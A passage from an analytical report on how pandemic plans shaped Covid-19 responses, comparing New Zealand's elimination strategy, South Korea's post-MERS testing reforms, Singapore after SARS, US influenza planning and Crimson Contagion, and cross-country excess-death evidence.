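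The government changed course within about two weeks. In mid-March Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister, announced a move from "flattening the curve" to "going hard and early". On 19 March, after 28 cases, she closed the border to nearly everyone except citizens and permanent residents, as The Loop's *New Zealand beat Covid-19 without a vaccine* recounts. Two days later she introduced four alert levels. Level 4 required people to stay at home and closed schools and all but essential businesses. The country reached that level on 25 March, two days after its case count passed 100 and before any deaths.

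In *New Zealand's COVID-19 elimination strategy*, Baker, Kvalsvig and Verrall (2020) date the commitment to elimination to 23 March, but concede that nobody had yet defined the strategy exactly or fully justified it. The health ministry drafted a paper on it in early April and published the confirmed strategy in early May. In August a court ruled that the first nine days of the lockdown had been justified but unlawful, because officials had not yet issued the order that would have made it enforceable.

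The alert levels replaced the plan's phases as a guide to what people could do, and ministers could raise or lower them for one region or the whole country. Under the influenza plan, clusters spreading out of control were the signal to stop trying to stamp out the virus, but under the new system they were a reason to impose stricter measures. Still, the government kept much of the old plan, including its language. Elimination was largely a decision to continue Keep It Out and Stamp It Out rather than move on to Manage It. Officials were extending work they had already begun, which may help explain why they could change so fast.

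The government used the elimination strategy to eliminate outbreaks three times, in March to May 2020, August to September 2020 and February to March 2021, according to *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework*, a study of the country's later restrictions.

### Elimination becomes the template

Kvalsvig and Baker (2021) observe in *How Aotearoa New Zealand rapidly revised its Covid-19 response strategy* that the lessons of one pandemic become the planning assumptions for the next. In New Zealand, lessons became assumptions within a single pandemic. By 2021, officials took for granted that they could stamp out any outbreak.

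That June the government asked the Strategic COVID-19 Public Health Advisory Group, led by the epidemiologist David Skegg, whether elimination could continue once international travel resumed. The group's *Future of the Elimination Strategy* (2021) concluded that elimination was still viable and was the best option. The group addressed the letter to Ayesha Verrall, who had helped to write the April 2020 case for elimination and was now an associate health minister. Its main argument was that elimination kept options open. If New Zealand gave up elimination and the virus became established, the country could probably never go back. If the costs of elimination came to outweigh the benefits, it would be "a simple matter" to follow other countries.

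The first part of this argument is sound. The second part assumes that leaving elimination would be easy, but nobody had prepared to leave. The advisers foresaw more transmissible variants and said that the government should review the strategy regularly. But they expected vaccination to make outbreaks easier to stamp out, and hoped that a high proportion of adults would be vaccinated by the end of the year. They also defined elimination as a continuing process of stamping out clusters, with occasional large outbreaks, so an outbreak did not by itself show that the strategy had failed. They did not specify any observation that would show this.

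The government's exercises followed the same template. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Our preparedness and response must keep improving* describes a 2021/22 performance target that required officials to hold exercises to show they were ready to carry out the elimination strategy. Officials reported meeting the target. Like the UK's Exercise Cygnus, these exercises were a poor way to find out what to do if the strategy stopped working.

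On 17 August 2021, ten weeks after the advisers' letter, health workers found a case of the Delta variant in the community. Only 38% of eligible people had received a vaccine dose. Most of the country left lockdown after three weeks, but Auckland stayed locked down for months, and the government never eliminated the outbreak.

In the first report of its two-phase inquiry, a Royal Commission found that the government had no "plan b", according to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024). The commissioners thought officials had wasted much of the "breathing room" between June 2020 and August 2021, when they could have reviewed the elimination strategy and planned a way out of it. Government papers from 2020 suggest that ministers meant to keep the strategy until the country was close to herd immunity, with about 90% of every population group vaccinated. But Skegg's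 group doubted vaccination would achieve herd immunity, so it was unclear when elimination should end.

Ministers were also slow to say that elimination had ended. On 4 October Ardern hinted at a new approach without naming its goal. The commissioners heard that decision-makers were reluctant to announce the change because they feared how the public would react to letting the virus become established. In December a "traffic light" system of restrictions, with a goal closer to suppression, replaced the alert levels.

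The second report, NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned's *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), covers February 2021 to October 2022. New commissioners judged that most decisions were considered and appropriate, but found that the government had not adapted its strategy early enough to later variants. RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) reports that the commissioners thought officials should have begun work on suppression much earlier in 2021 and considered the possibility of an outbreak they could not contain.

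The two sets of commissioners disagree about the length of Auckland's lockdown. The first found it justified because it gave Māori and Pacific communities more time to get vaccinated, but noted that Victoria and New South Wales had ended their lockdowns at lower levels of vaccination without a resulting rise in cases. The second concluded that the lockdown lasted longer than necessary. Simeon Brown, the current health minister, has used this finding to criticise the previous government, while Chris Hipkins, who was Covid-19 response minister at the time, says that ministers used the best evidence they had. The disagreement is partly about fairness, because ending the lockdown earlier would have reduced the burden on Auckland as a whole but put the least vaccinated groups at greater risk.

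### Deaths and social costs

By June 2021, New Zealand had recorded 26 deaths from Covid-19, while Scotland, which also has a little over five million people, had recorded more than 10,000. By January 2024, Covid-19 had caused or contributed to about 5,500 deaths in New Zealand, or roughly one for every thousand people. More than 99% of these deaths came after the advisers wrote their letter, and most of the population had time to get vaccinated before those deaths occurred. According to the first commissioners' report, vaccination saved an estimated 6,500 lives. RNZ (2024) reported that New Zealand had one of the lowest Covid-19 death rates in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Being an island nation also helped keep the rate low.

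The border controls were hard on people who were abroad. By June 2022 about 230,000 arrivals had passed through hotels the government had turned into quarantine facilities. There were never enough rooms, and people compared the booking system to a "cruel lottery". Some families spent years apart and missed weddings, funerals and the last days of relatives. In New Zealand, hospitals delayed other care, cancer screening fell and fewer children received their routine vaccinations.

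*Preparing for the next pandemic* (French, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes New Zealand's Covid-19 response as broadly successful but inequitable. Māori and Pacific people suffered more from the disease and the economic damage, and health services were slow to fund Māori and Pacific community providers to deliver vaccines. Lockdowns were short by international standards but strict, and they were hardest on people with low incomes, insecure jobs or crowded homes.

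Only some of these harms come from keeping elimination too long. Closing the border separated families from the first weeks, when the case for the strategy was strongest. The harms of the later months in Auckland are easier to attribute to the lack of an alternative. The vaccine mandates of 2021 added to the anger, but they were a separate decision. Hunt (2026) reports in *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government's response slow, but balanced* that they covered nearly 40% of the workforce. Hipkins later said the government had "lost the room in Auckland", according to Shepparton News. The second set of commissioners heard from people who had lost all faith in government.

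### Why the second change was slower

In March 2020 officials had little attachment to the influenza plan. Many of them barely knew it, and the people running the response soon decided that it did not suit Covid-19. UK ministers had been reassured that they were well prepared, but New Zealand's advisers could see that their hospitals would be overwhelmed. They had also seen China's results, and they had to decide quickly because each week of delay would have made elimination harder. With about 100 cases, the country could still try elimination and return to mitigation if it failed.

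By 2021 these conditions had reversed. Elimination had succeeded three times and saved thousands of lives, so the evidence for keeping it looked strong until Delta arrived. The new evidence was also harder to interpret. Falling cases in China had shown that control was possible, but rising cases in Auckland could mean either that elimination had failed or that it needed a few more weeks. The first change was expected to reduce deaths, but the second required ministers to accept that more people would catch the virus and some would die.

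Nobody had the job of preparing for that choice. Hipkins told the first inquiry that the government had "everyone focused on 'right now'" and needed a separate group to plan the next steps. The commissioners in the second phase recommend a stronger strategic function at the centre of government and independent reviews of pandemic measures. They also want any future government that adopts elimination to present it as temporary from the start. That would make the end of the strategy easier to announce, but officials would still need a detailed plan to replace it.

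In July 2024 the Ministry of Health replaced the influenza plan with an interim *New Zealand Pandemic Plan* (2024), which also covers coronaviruses. David Murdoch, a member of Skegg's group, and Ashley Bloomfield, who led the ministry in 2020, welcomed it as a start. In Scimex's *The next pandemic is inevitable. Will NZ be ready?*, they call for annual updates and exercises with different pandemic scenarios. Researchers at the Public Health Communication Centre still favour elimination for pandemics at least as severe as Covid-19. The commissioners' findings are compatible with this view. Both inquiries accept that elimination saved lives in 2020, and they fault the government for not planning what would follow it.

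## South Korea's preparations after MERS

South Korea planned for a coronavirus because it had handled one badly in 2015. On 4 May that year, a businessman flew home from Bahrain with MERS and fell ill a week later. Park, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak*, found that he visited four medical facilities and came into contact with 742 people before the National Medical Center admitted him on 20 May. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, reports that five patients infected 153 of the 186 people who caught the disease, with one of the five infecting 85.

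The government at first refused to say which hospitals were treating MERS patients. *Preventive Behavioral Responses to the 2015 Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus Outbreak* reports that this frightened the public and led to more infections. People did not know which hospitals to avoid, and doctors elsewhere could not tell that a feverish patient had just come from one of them. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* estimates that the outbreak cost the country about $2.6 billion in tourism revenue.

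Testing was slow too. Until 30 May, only the national disease control agency could test for the virus. It then brought in 17 regional public laboratories, followed by commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, by which time new cases were already falling. No manufacturer had an approved test kit, so hospitals had to use kits sold only for research, and officials needed time to work out which were reliable.

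### Reforms between 2015 and 2019

A special parliamentary committee held nine hearings on the outbreak. The government then gave the disease control agency more authority and an emergency centre with epidemiologists on duty around the clock. Parliament also changed the infectious disease law to require officials to disclose information about an outbreak during an emergency. Officials could trace patients' movements using credit card records, security cameras and mobile phones, as the Munk School's *From MERS to COVID-19* describes.

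The government created an emergency approval procedure for test kits. In an emergency, the drug regulator could let laboratories use a kit that was not yet licensed if the head of the disease control agency requested it. Medical experts had recommended copying the idea from the United States. Regulators first used the procedure in August 2016, for kits to detect MERS and Zika, a virus spread mainly by mosquitoes. It took about 60 days to approve the Zika kits and prepare private laboratories to use them.

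In 2018 the agency began preparing for outbreaks of unknown cause. Its laboratory staff sorted infectious diseases into five groups by their symptoms and drew up a sequence of tests for each group, as Kim, Kang and colleagues recount in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*. For a respiratory illness, they would test for 31 known pathogens. If they found none, the cause might be a new pathogen.

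### From an exercise to 20,000 tests a day

On 17 December 2019, two weeks before officials in Wuhan announced an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia, about two dozen South Korean specialists held a tabletop exercise. The Japan Times (2020) reported that in their scenario, a family caught pneumonia on a trip to China and infected colleagues and medical staff. The specialists concluded that the agency needed a test for coronaviruses in general, and laboratory staff had one ready in early January. The test copies two short stretches of a gene that coronaviruses share, and staff then read the sequence to identify the coronavirus. This let them detect a coronavirus that nobody had described yet.

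They tested the first suspected patient on 7 January and found nothing. China released the new virus's genome on 12 January. A week later a woman arriving from Wuhan tested positive on the general coronavirus test, and her virus's sequence matched the published genome. She became South Korea's first confirmed case on 20 January. By 24 January all 18 regional public laboratories were running the general test, and by the end of the month they also had a faster one specific to the new virus.

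The agency brought in private laboratories before there was a large outbreak. On 28 January, after only four confirmed cases, it invited manufacturers to submit kits, and the next day it published its own testing method as a reference for them. Regulators approved the first kit on 4 February. Three days later 47 medical institutions began testing, completing in 10 days a process that had taken 60 for Zika. On the same day the government announced a plan to increase the supply of kits from 200 to 3,000 a day. By 9 March, 118 institutions could run a combined total of about 20,000 tests a day.

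South Korea soon needed this capacity. On 18 February the city of Daegu confirmed its first case, in a patient connected to the Shincheonji Church who had not travelled to an affected area. Within a month the city of 2.5 million people had over 6,200 cases. Health workers set out to test about 9,000 church members, including those who felt well. By 5 March the country had done 145,000 tests, more than the United States, France, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom combined. Officials reconstructed patients' routes from card and phone records and texted the routes to nearby residents. The government began a social distancing campaign on 29 February but never imposed a full lockdown. By 1 June the country had recorded 271 deaths.

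The rest of the country's response was slower than the laboratories'. Minyoung Her, a physician in Pyeongtaek, one of the cities where MERS had spread, wrote in *How Is COVID-19 Affecting South Korea?* (2020) that the country was not fully alert to the danger until mid-February and that the government dismissed a recommendation from medical advisers to strengthen border controls. Kang, Kwon and Kim (2020) report in *COVID-19 health system response monitor* that the government raised the national alert to the highest level on 23 February, five days after the first case in Daegu.

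Kim compares South Korea with the United States, where regulators also approved their first test kit on 4 February. By 25 February the United States had tested 425 cases and South Korea had tested more than 35,000. Kim attributes the difference to the events that led each country to create its approval procedure. American legislators created theirs after the anthrax letters of 2001, mainly to distribute drugs and vaccines quickly after an attack, while South Korea created its own to find infected people. The procedures alone cannot explain the gap, because the American one also covered tests and regulators used it to approve a kit on the same day. South Korea had also spent the years since MERS working with private laboratories, and it had already used them for Zika.

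### How closely MERS resembles Covid-19

| Feature | MERS in South Korea, 2015 | Covid-19, early 2020 | Consequence for the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of virus | Coronavirus | Coronavirus | The general coronavirus test worked |
| Vaccine or proven drug | None | None | Testing, tracing and isolation were the main tools |
| Super-spreading | Five patients caused 82% of cases | Many Daegu cases linked to one church | Investigating clusters found many patients |
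| Usual place of infection | Hospitals | Households and communities | Hospital precautions could not stop most of the spread |
| When patients infect others | Mainly once clearly ill | Often before symptoms, or without any | Health workers had to test people who felt well |
| Deaths among confirmed cases | 20% | About 2% | Most patients did not need a hospital bed |

People with SARS or MERS shed much of the virus only after symptoms begin, so they mostly infect others after seeking medical help, according to *A Review of SARS-CoV-2 and the Ongoing Clinical Trials*. *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, a systematic review, reports that SARS patients were most infectious 7 to 10 days after falling ill and that virus levels in MERS patients peaked in the second week. A health service can therefore prevent most infections by isolating such patients within a few days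 of their first symptoms.

Kim describes MERS as a disease that also spreads from people without symptoms, which would make it more like COVID-19. There was little sign of this in South Korea. *Asymptomatic Middle East Respiratory Syndrome coronavirus infection using a serologic survey* reports that antibody tests of 1,610 contacts of MERS patients found one previously unnoticed symptomless infection. The same study puts the share of asymptomatic infections in the Korean outbreak at 1.6%, while roughly 28% of infections in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Iran were asymptomatic or mild. South Korea therefore drew its lessons from an outbreak that was unusual even for MERS and made infected people seem easier to spot than they often are.

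### Where the lessons of MERS failed

At the start of 2020, South Korea's policy was to admit every confirmed COVID-19 patient to a negative-pressure hospital room, which keeps contaminated air from flowing out. This had been feasible for the small number of MERS patients, but it failed within days in Daegu. By 21 February the city had 59 patients but had found suitable rooms for only 15, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Lessons from a COVID-19 hospital, Republic of Korea*.

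*Community Treatment Centers for Isolation of Asymptomatic and Mildly Symptomatic Patients* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that at the worst point more than 2,000 people with confirmed infections were waiting at home for a bed, and that several died there or on the way to hospital. Meanwhile, people with mild illness occupied beds. Some refused to move because they had come first, according to Her, who argues that hospitals should have sorted patients by severity from the beginning.

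On 1 March the government decided to reserve hospital beds for severe cases. It opened the first community treatment centre the next day, and by 19 March it had converted dormitories and state-run institutions into 16 centres with 3,818 beds. Choi and colleagues followed 568 patients at three of these centres. About three quarters never developed symptoms, and only 12 had to move to a hospital. The government corrected its mistake quickly, but it could have prepared these centres in advance if planners had considered a milder coronavirus with many more patients.

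Experience of MERS was very useful inside hospitals. Doctors who had treated the disease helped to convert Daegu Dongsan Hospital for Covid-19 patients in a single day, with separate entrances and lifts for patients and staff. One nurse caught the virus, out of 906 people who worked there.

Mass testing also helped, partly for a reason planners had not had in mind. After MERS, they wanted to diagnose sick people before those people infected others in hospital. With Covid-19, laboratories could use the same capacity to find infected people who felt well. About 90% of the patients in the three treatment centres had no symptoms when they arrived, and a system that waited for people to fall ill would have missed many of them.

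Officials also went too far in correcting the secrecy of 2015. They published patients' movements in such detail that people worried about their privacy, and in March, April and June the agency issued guidance on what to release. In May there was a backlash against gay men after an outbreak in Seoul nightclubs, and fewer men came forward for testing, according to the Munk School. The disclosures were meant to help control the epidemic, but in this case they probably discouraged some infected people from getting tested. In October the agency told local authorities to delete published routes after 14 days.

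The emergency approval procedure also had a gap. It came under the law on medical devices, so it covered test kits but not drugs or vaccines. Legislators had written it with tracing, isolation and quarantine in mind, the methods health workers had used to end the MERS outbreak without a vaccine. Kim notes that South Korea was much slower than the United States to authorise new Covid-19 vaccines.

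### Singapore and Hong Kong after SARS

Singapore had based its plans on the 2003 SARS outbreak. It set up a ministerial taskforce on 22 January 2020, the day before its first confirmed case, and its contact tracers kept the early outbreaks small. The country did not reach 1,000 cases until 1 April. But Asia News Network's *Singapore flags errors, good calls and lessons* quotes the government's later admission that "we had not adequately challenged certain assumptions" taken from SARS.

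The government assumed that COVID-19, like SARS, would not spread easily, so it told people to wear a mask only if they felt unwell. Masks were also scarce, and officials wanted to keep them for health workers. In April 2020 the government reversed its advice and made masks compulsory. It has since said that it should have been less definite at the start. The shortage would have justified asking healthy people to leave masks for hospital staff, but not telling them that they didn't need one.

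The assumption that people without symptoms could not spread the virus did more damage. Singapore found its first case in a migrant workers' dormitory on 8 February and followed its SARS procedures, believing they were adequate, according to Asia News Network's *Vaccination kept Singapore's Covid-19 death rate low*. By mid-March investigators had evidence against this belief. *Presymptomatic Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* reports that they attributed ten of 157 infections acquired in Singapore to contact with someone who had not yet fallen ill. This share, 6.4%, is probably an undercount, because investigators could recognise such cases only where they knew who had infected whom.

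The dormitory outbreak accelerated in late March. On 5 April the government locked down two dormitories, and within three days the virus had spread to at least nine more, according to the Singapore Prime Minister's Office's *White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (2023). On 7 April the country entered a partial lockdown. By October health workers had identified more than 50,000 infections in the dormitories.

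A study of one dormitory, *Factors influencing SARS-CoV-2 transmission and outbreak control measures in densely populated settings*, helps explain why the SARS procedures could not work. Each infected resident initially infected about 4.4 others. At that rate, isolating people at their first symptoms is enough only if fewer than 23% of infections (1/R) come from people who have no symptoms at the time. The study found that residents without symptoms were a major source of infection, as were those who felt ill but did not see a doctor. About 76% of the residents eventually caught the virus. Crowding contributed as much as the template did, since each resident had about 30 close contacts.

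Few of the workers died, largely because most were young and healthy. The same mistake in nursing homes could have killed many people. In its *Release on White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (2023), the Prime Minister's Office concluded that Singapore needs to plan for a broader range of pandemic scenarios.

Hong Kong had also rebuilt its defences after SARS. *Capacity-Learning Paradox* (Sharma, Wu and Papyshev, 2025) found that both cities closed many of the gaps they had discovered in 2003, but had new weaknesses in 2020, including poor coordination across borders and a response that didn't include everyone. The paper also argues that technical expertise is of limited use to a government without public trust, so two cities can learn from the same outbreak and still respond differently to the next one.

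### Foresight or luck

South Korean officials reformed what had just failed, as American officials had done after the anthrax letters. Nobody in South Korea seems to have compared MERS with influenza and chosen the more useful template. To that extent the country prepared for its last disaster, and it was fortunate that the next one was also a coronavirus. In a severe influenza pandemic, laboratories could still have expanded testing, but contact tracers would have had much less time between one case and the next. Regulators would also have had no emergency procedure for approving a new antiviral or vaccine.

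Luck is only part of the explanation. South Korean regulators and laboratories had practised emergency approval on Zika, which is not a coronavirus and spreads differently. The 2018 test sequences started from a patient's symptoms, so staff could use them without knowing the cause. The December 2019 exercise was very well timed, but laboratory staff chose its subject deliberately. They reasoned that coronaviruses are likely to produce new variants because they infect both animals and people, so they prepared for one that was not MERS.

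South Korean officials mostly used the 2015 outbreak to find faults in their own response, such as slow approval of tests and too few laboratories, while British officials based a small, hospital-based scenario on it. South Korea's repairs were useful in a much larger epidemic. But its officials still assumed an outbreak the size of the one in 2015 when they planned to put every patient in a hospital room, and that part of the plan collapsed within days of the first case in Daegu.

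## Whether the choice of template explains the outcomes of 2020

The UK and New Zealand both began 2020 with plans for influenza, but Covid-19 killed a far larger share of the population in the UK. This difference may mean that the template mattered little, and that geography, luck or the quality of government mattered more. The United States is a good test of this objection. Its officials had also planned mainly for influenza, and five months before the first American case they had rehearsed their response to a pandemic that began in China.

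### The American plans and Crimson Contagion

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote its first pandemic influenza plan in 2005 and last updated it in 2017. In 2018, HHS and the disaster relief agency, FEMA, revised a separate action plan for the wider government, which they had also designed mainly for influenza. But White House security staff included a new coronavirus among the possible threats in a 2016 "playbook". Luciana Borio, a former White House director for biodefence, told Senate investigators that the playbook was a simple roadmap and not very helpful to public health experts.

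*Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, concludes that federal planners focused too narrowly on influenza from 2005 to 2019. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held 15 pandemic exercises between 2010 and 2019, and 13 of them were about influenza.

The largest American exercise was Crimson Contagion, which the Department of Health and Human Services ran from 13 to 16 August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 avian influenza and carry it home. The first American case appears in Chicago, and forecasters expect 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and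 586,000 deaths in the United States.

Participants began 47 days after that first case, so they skipped the weeks in which health workers might still have contained the virus. British officials had likewise set Exercise Cygnus in the seventh week of a pandemic. Counting from the first confirmed American case of Covid-19, on 21 January 2020, day 47 was 8 March. By then the country had gone through all of February with hardly any testing. The organisers of Crimson Contagion gave each day its own federal topics, such as coordination, information sharing and finance, but none of the topics was testing.

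The exercise did expose confusion over who was in charge. HHS was supposed to lead, but it had no legal power to assign work to other departments and no money to pay them for it. FEMA can do both after a natural disaster, but participants did not know whether the relevant law covered a pandemic. Both agencies sent briefings to the White House, and people were unsure which agency's were official. HHS also concluded that it would need more than $10 billion at once, and that American factories could not make enough masks, needles and syringes.

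The report came out in January 2020, and several officials told the Senate investigators that this was too late to act on it. Rick Bright, who ran the HHS office that develops vaccines and drugs for emergencies, said drafts had circulated earlier and many people ignored them. The confusion then recurred. HHS led the response until 26 February, when the White House put Vice President Mike Pence in charge, and on 18 March President Donald Trump ordered FEMA to take over. FEMA had never led the response to an infectious disease, and no federal plan had called for it to do so.

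### Failures of the template and failures of execution

One way to sort the American failures is by whether they would also have happened in an influenza pandemic. The confusion over leadership would have, since it had already happened in an influenza exercise.

The shortage of masks would also have happened under a different template. In 2015 the CDC estimated that health workers would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) in an influenza pandemic. In January 2020 the national stockpile held 12.5 million, less than 1% of the lower figure, and many had expired. Officials had never replaced the equipment they sent out during the 2009 influenza pandemic because they lacked the money, and they signed no large contracts for protective equipment until 21 March 2020. An influenza planner who followed the government's own estimates would have bought far more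 respirators.

The choice of template explains only some of the failures in testing. The CDC's first test kits did not work properly, which delayed testing by at least three weeks, and its officials still disagree about the cause. A laboratory can make such a mistake with any virus. But the CDC had no substitute ready. It relied on public health laboratories, which are not designed for large-scale testing, and the national stockpile contained no swabs. The UK's influenza plans had left a similar gap. The CDC also restricted tests mostly to people who had been in China or had met a confirmed patient. It kept this rule until 27 February, although data from early February showed that most cases outside China did not involve travel there. By the end of February it had tested fewer than 1,200 people.

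The influenza template might have helped in one respect. In late January, Chinese scientists told the deputy national security adviser that the virus was spreading uncontrolled and that about half of cases spread without symptoms. They advised, "don't think 2003, think 1918", meaning influenza instead of SARS. The administration nevertheless spent February trying to keep the virus out. American influenza planners had at least considered what to do once that failed, and participants in Crimson Contagion had practised social distancing and school closures. The government issued its first nationwide guidance on such measures on 16 March, 55 days after the first confirmed case. Its main error in February was to continue containment without the tests to make it work. Firmer belief in the influenza plan would probably have led it to act sooner.

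In *The Federal Response to COVID-19* (2022), Nancy Knauer, a law professor at Temple University, argues that the administration disregarded fifteen years of pandemic planning, so nobody can know whether the plans would have worked. She calls this a failure of political will. Her argument weakens the case for blaming the influenza template for what happened in the United States, because officials who ignored the plans can hardly have been misled by them. But it underrates the faults in the plans. Participants in the Crimson Contagion exercise tried to follow them and still could not work out who had the authority to do what. And even with the political will to act in February 2020, officials would not have been able to obtain a billion respirators.

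### Comparing excess deaths

Countries counted Covid-19 deaths differently, so researchers often compare excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares excess death rates for 193 countries and territories over 2020 and 2021. It adjusts the rates to a common age structure because Covid-19 is much more dangerous to older people.

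| Group | Number | Mean excess deaths per 100,000 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit elimination strategy | 5 | −2.1 | 7.5 |
| All others | 188 | 166.5 | 154.1 |
| Islands | 48 | 64.8 | 84.8 |
| Non-islands | 145 | 194.3 | 158.9 |
| Western Europe | 24 | 27.4 | 14.5 |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 69.0 | 31.5 |

The standard deviation measures how much countries within a group differ. It does not measure the uncertainty in the estimates, which can be large. The central estimate of excess deaths worldwide up to June 2024 is 27.3 million, with a 95% interval from 19.3 to 36.3 million.

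The five places with an elimination strategy were Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. The gap of 169 between them and everywhere else is weak evidence about the effect of templates, because the other places include many poor countries. The mean in sub-Saharan Africa was 312. Western Europe is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is about 30.

The table allows a rough estimate of the American figure. With only two countries in the group, a mean of 69.0 and a standard deviation of 31.5 imply that one had about 91 excess deaths per 100,000 and the other about 47. The higher figure is almost certainly the American one, and it is more than three times the Western European average. Western governments in general had put influenza first, so that shared template cannot explain why the United States did so much worse. The United States was still far from the worst in the world.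 According to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* (2022), *The Economist*'s own estimates of excess deaths were higher for Russia, Mexico, Turkey and India, among others.

The comparison also depends on which countries count as having pursued elimination. Earlier studies had put Japan, South Korea and Iceland in that group, but Boyd and his colleagues moved them out because their governments had not really adopted elimination as a goal. Those colleagues include Baker and Kvalsvig, who had argued for the strategy in New Zealand. Japan and Iceland had fewer deaths than expected over the two years, so a rich island could do well without formally aiming for elimination.

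### What the Global Health Security Index measured

If the template mattered little, general preparedness might explain the results better. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, was an attempt to measure general preparedness. It scored countries in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the wider political and economic risks. The United States and the UK ranked near the top. *Should policy makers trust composite indices* (2021) points out that by June 2020 they were among the worst-hit countries, while Jamaica and Fiji, ranked among the least prepared, had virtually eliminated the virus.

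Part of the explanation is that better-prepared countries also counted their dead more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) compares countries 300 days after their first reported case. Reported death rates tended, if anything, to be higher in countries with higher index scores. After the researchers adjusted for missing data and age, a 10% higher score was associated with a death rate about 10% lower. The interval ran from no difference to 19.5% lower, so this is weak evidence that preparedness helped.

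The result also depends on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied the larger European Union countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the relationship had disappeared, and by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55). Vaccination had begun by then, and well-organised health systems may have vaccinated people faster.

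*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries using the 2021 edition of the index. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship was weaker within the group of rich countries and within the group of emerging economies. To a large extent, the index was probably measuring how rich a country was.

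Even a perfect list of capacities would not show what officials meant to do with them. A country could score well for its laboratories, hospitals and written plans while its officials believed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus. The scores did not measure which template officials used, so the index's poor record is not evidence that the template was unimportant.

### Geography, timing, trust and leadership

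Islands had about a third of the excess mortality of other countries. Boyd and his colleagues found that, among islands that fully closed their borders, those that kept them closed longer had fewer excess deaths (a correlation of −0.62), while there was hardly any relationship in other countries. But when they also adjusted for government corruption in the 19 islands with data, the estimated effect of border closure shrank by about two thirds and could have been due to chance. Well-governed islands may have kept their borders closed longer and also done many other things well. The UK is an island country, but its influenza planners had dismissed border controls, so the template influenced whether the country used its geography.

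The date the virus arrived cannot explain the contrast between South Korea and the United States, which confirmed their first cases a day apart. It matters more for New Zealand, which locked down on 25 March, two days after the UK, but confirmed its first case on 28 February, about four weeks after the UK did. If infections double every four days, a virus that starts spreading four weeks earlier will have gone through seven more doublings and infected 128 times as many people by the same date. The late start also gave New Zealand's advisers time to learn from China, although the extra weeks would have helped much less without the change of doctrine.

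Trust has better statistical support than most explanations. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimated infections in 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted them for factors such as season, altitude and income. It then tested 28 measures that governments might influence. Preparedness indices and health-care capacity had no meaningful relationship with infections. Infections were lower where people trusted their government, and lower still where they trusted each other. If the relationship is causal, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level would have prevented 40% of infections worldwide (interval 24% to 51%), and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13% (6% to 18%).

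Those are large effects, but the researchers tested each measure separately, and countries with little trust between people also tend to have more inequality and corruption. Within the United States, where the federal plans were the same for everyone, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2024) also reports lower mortality where social trust was higher. The background factors in the international study left about 60% of the variation in infections unexplained. None of the study's 28 measures recorded which disease a country had planned for, so it neither supports nor rules out an effect of the template.

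Leadership is harder to measure, because each country had only one national government to observe at a time. But the US government did make decisions that no plan required. After a CDC official warned on 25 February that everyday life would be disrupted, the White House insisted on approving the agency's public statements. It then kept the CDC from holding briefings between 10 March and 11 June. At the 3 April press conference where the government recommended face masks, Trump said he would not wear one. Decisions like these probably also reduced trust, so leadership and trust overlap as explanations.

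### Whether suppression became a template too

This report has so far treated mitigation as the mistake and suppression or elimination as the correction. The philosophers Streicher and Broadbent object to this in *Pandemic response strategies and threshold phenomena* (2023). Early in the pandemic, Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London had called the difference between suppression and mitigation "fundamental", because they expected very different death tolls depending on whether a country brought R below 1. Streicher and Broadbent reply that R eventually falls below 1 in every epidemic wave, as people become immune or change their behaviour. An early lockdown that left R just above 1 might count as mitigation, while the same lockdown imposed late, when R was about to fall below 1 anyway, might count as suppression, even though the early one would save more lives.

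They tested the idea on 46 of the world's richest countries. They compared recorded cases in each country up to 1 July 2021, when most governments were still suppressing the virus, with the total up to November 2022. Their measure is (total cases − 2 × early cases) / total cases. A country with a million cases scores 60% if 200,000 of them came early, and zero if half did.

Countries that scored below 30% had 200 to 491 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people, those between 70% and 90% had 80 to 320, and those above 90% had 29 to 61. The ranges overlap heavily except for that of the last group, which consists mostly of islands that had eliminated the virus for long periods. Streicher and Broadbent conclude that deaths fell gradually as suppression increased, and that elimination is the only real threshold.

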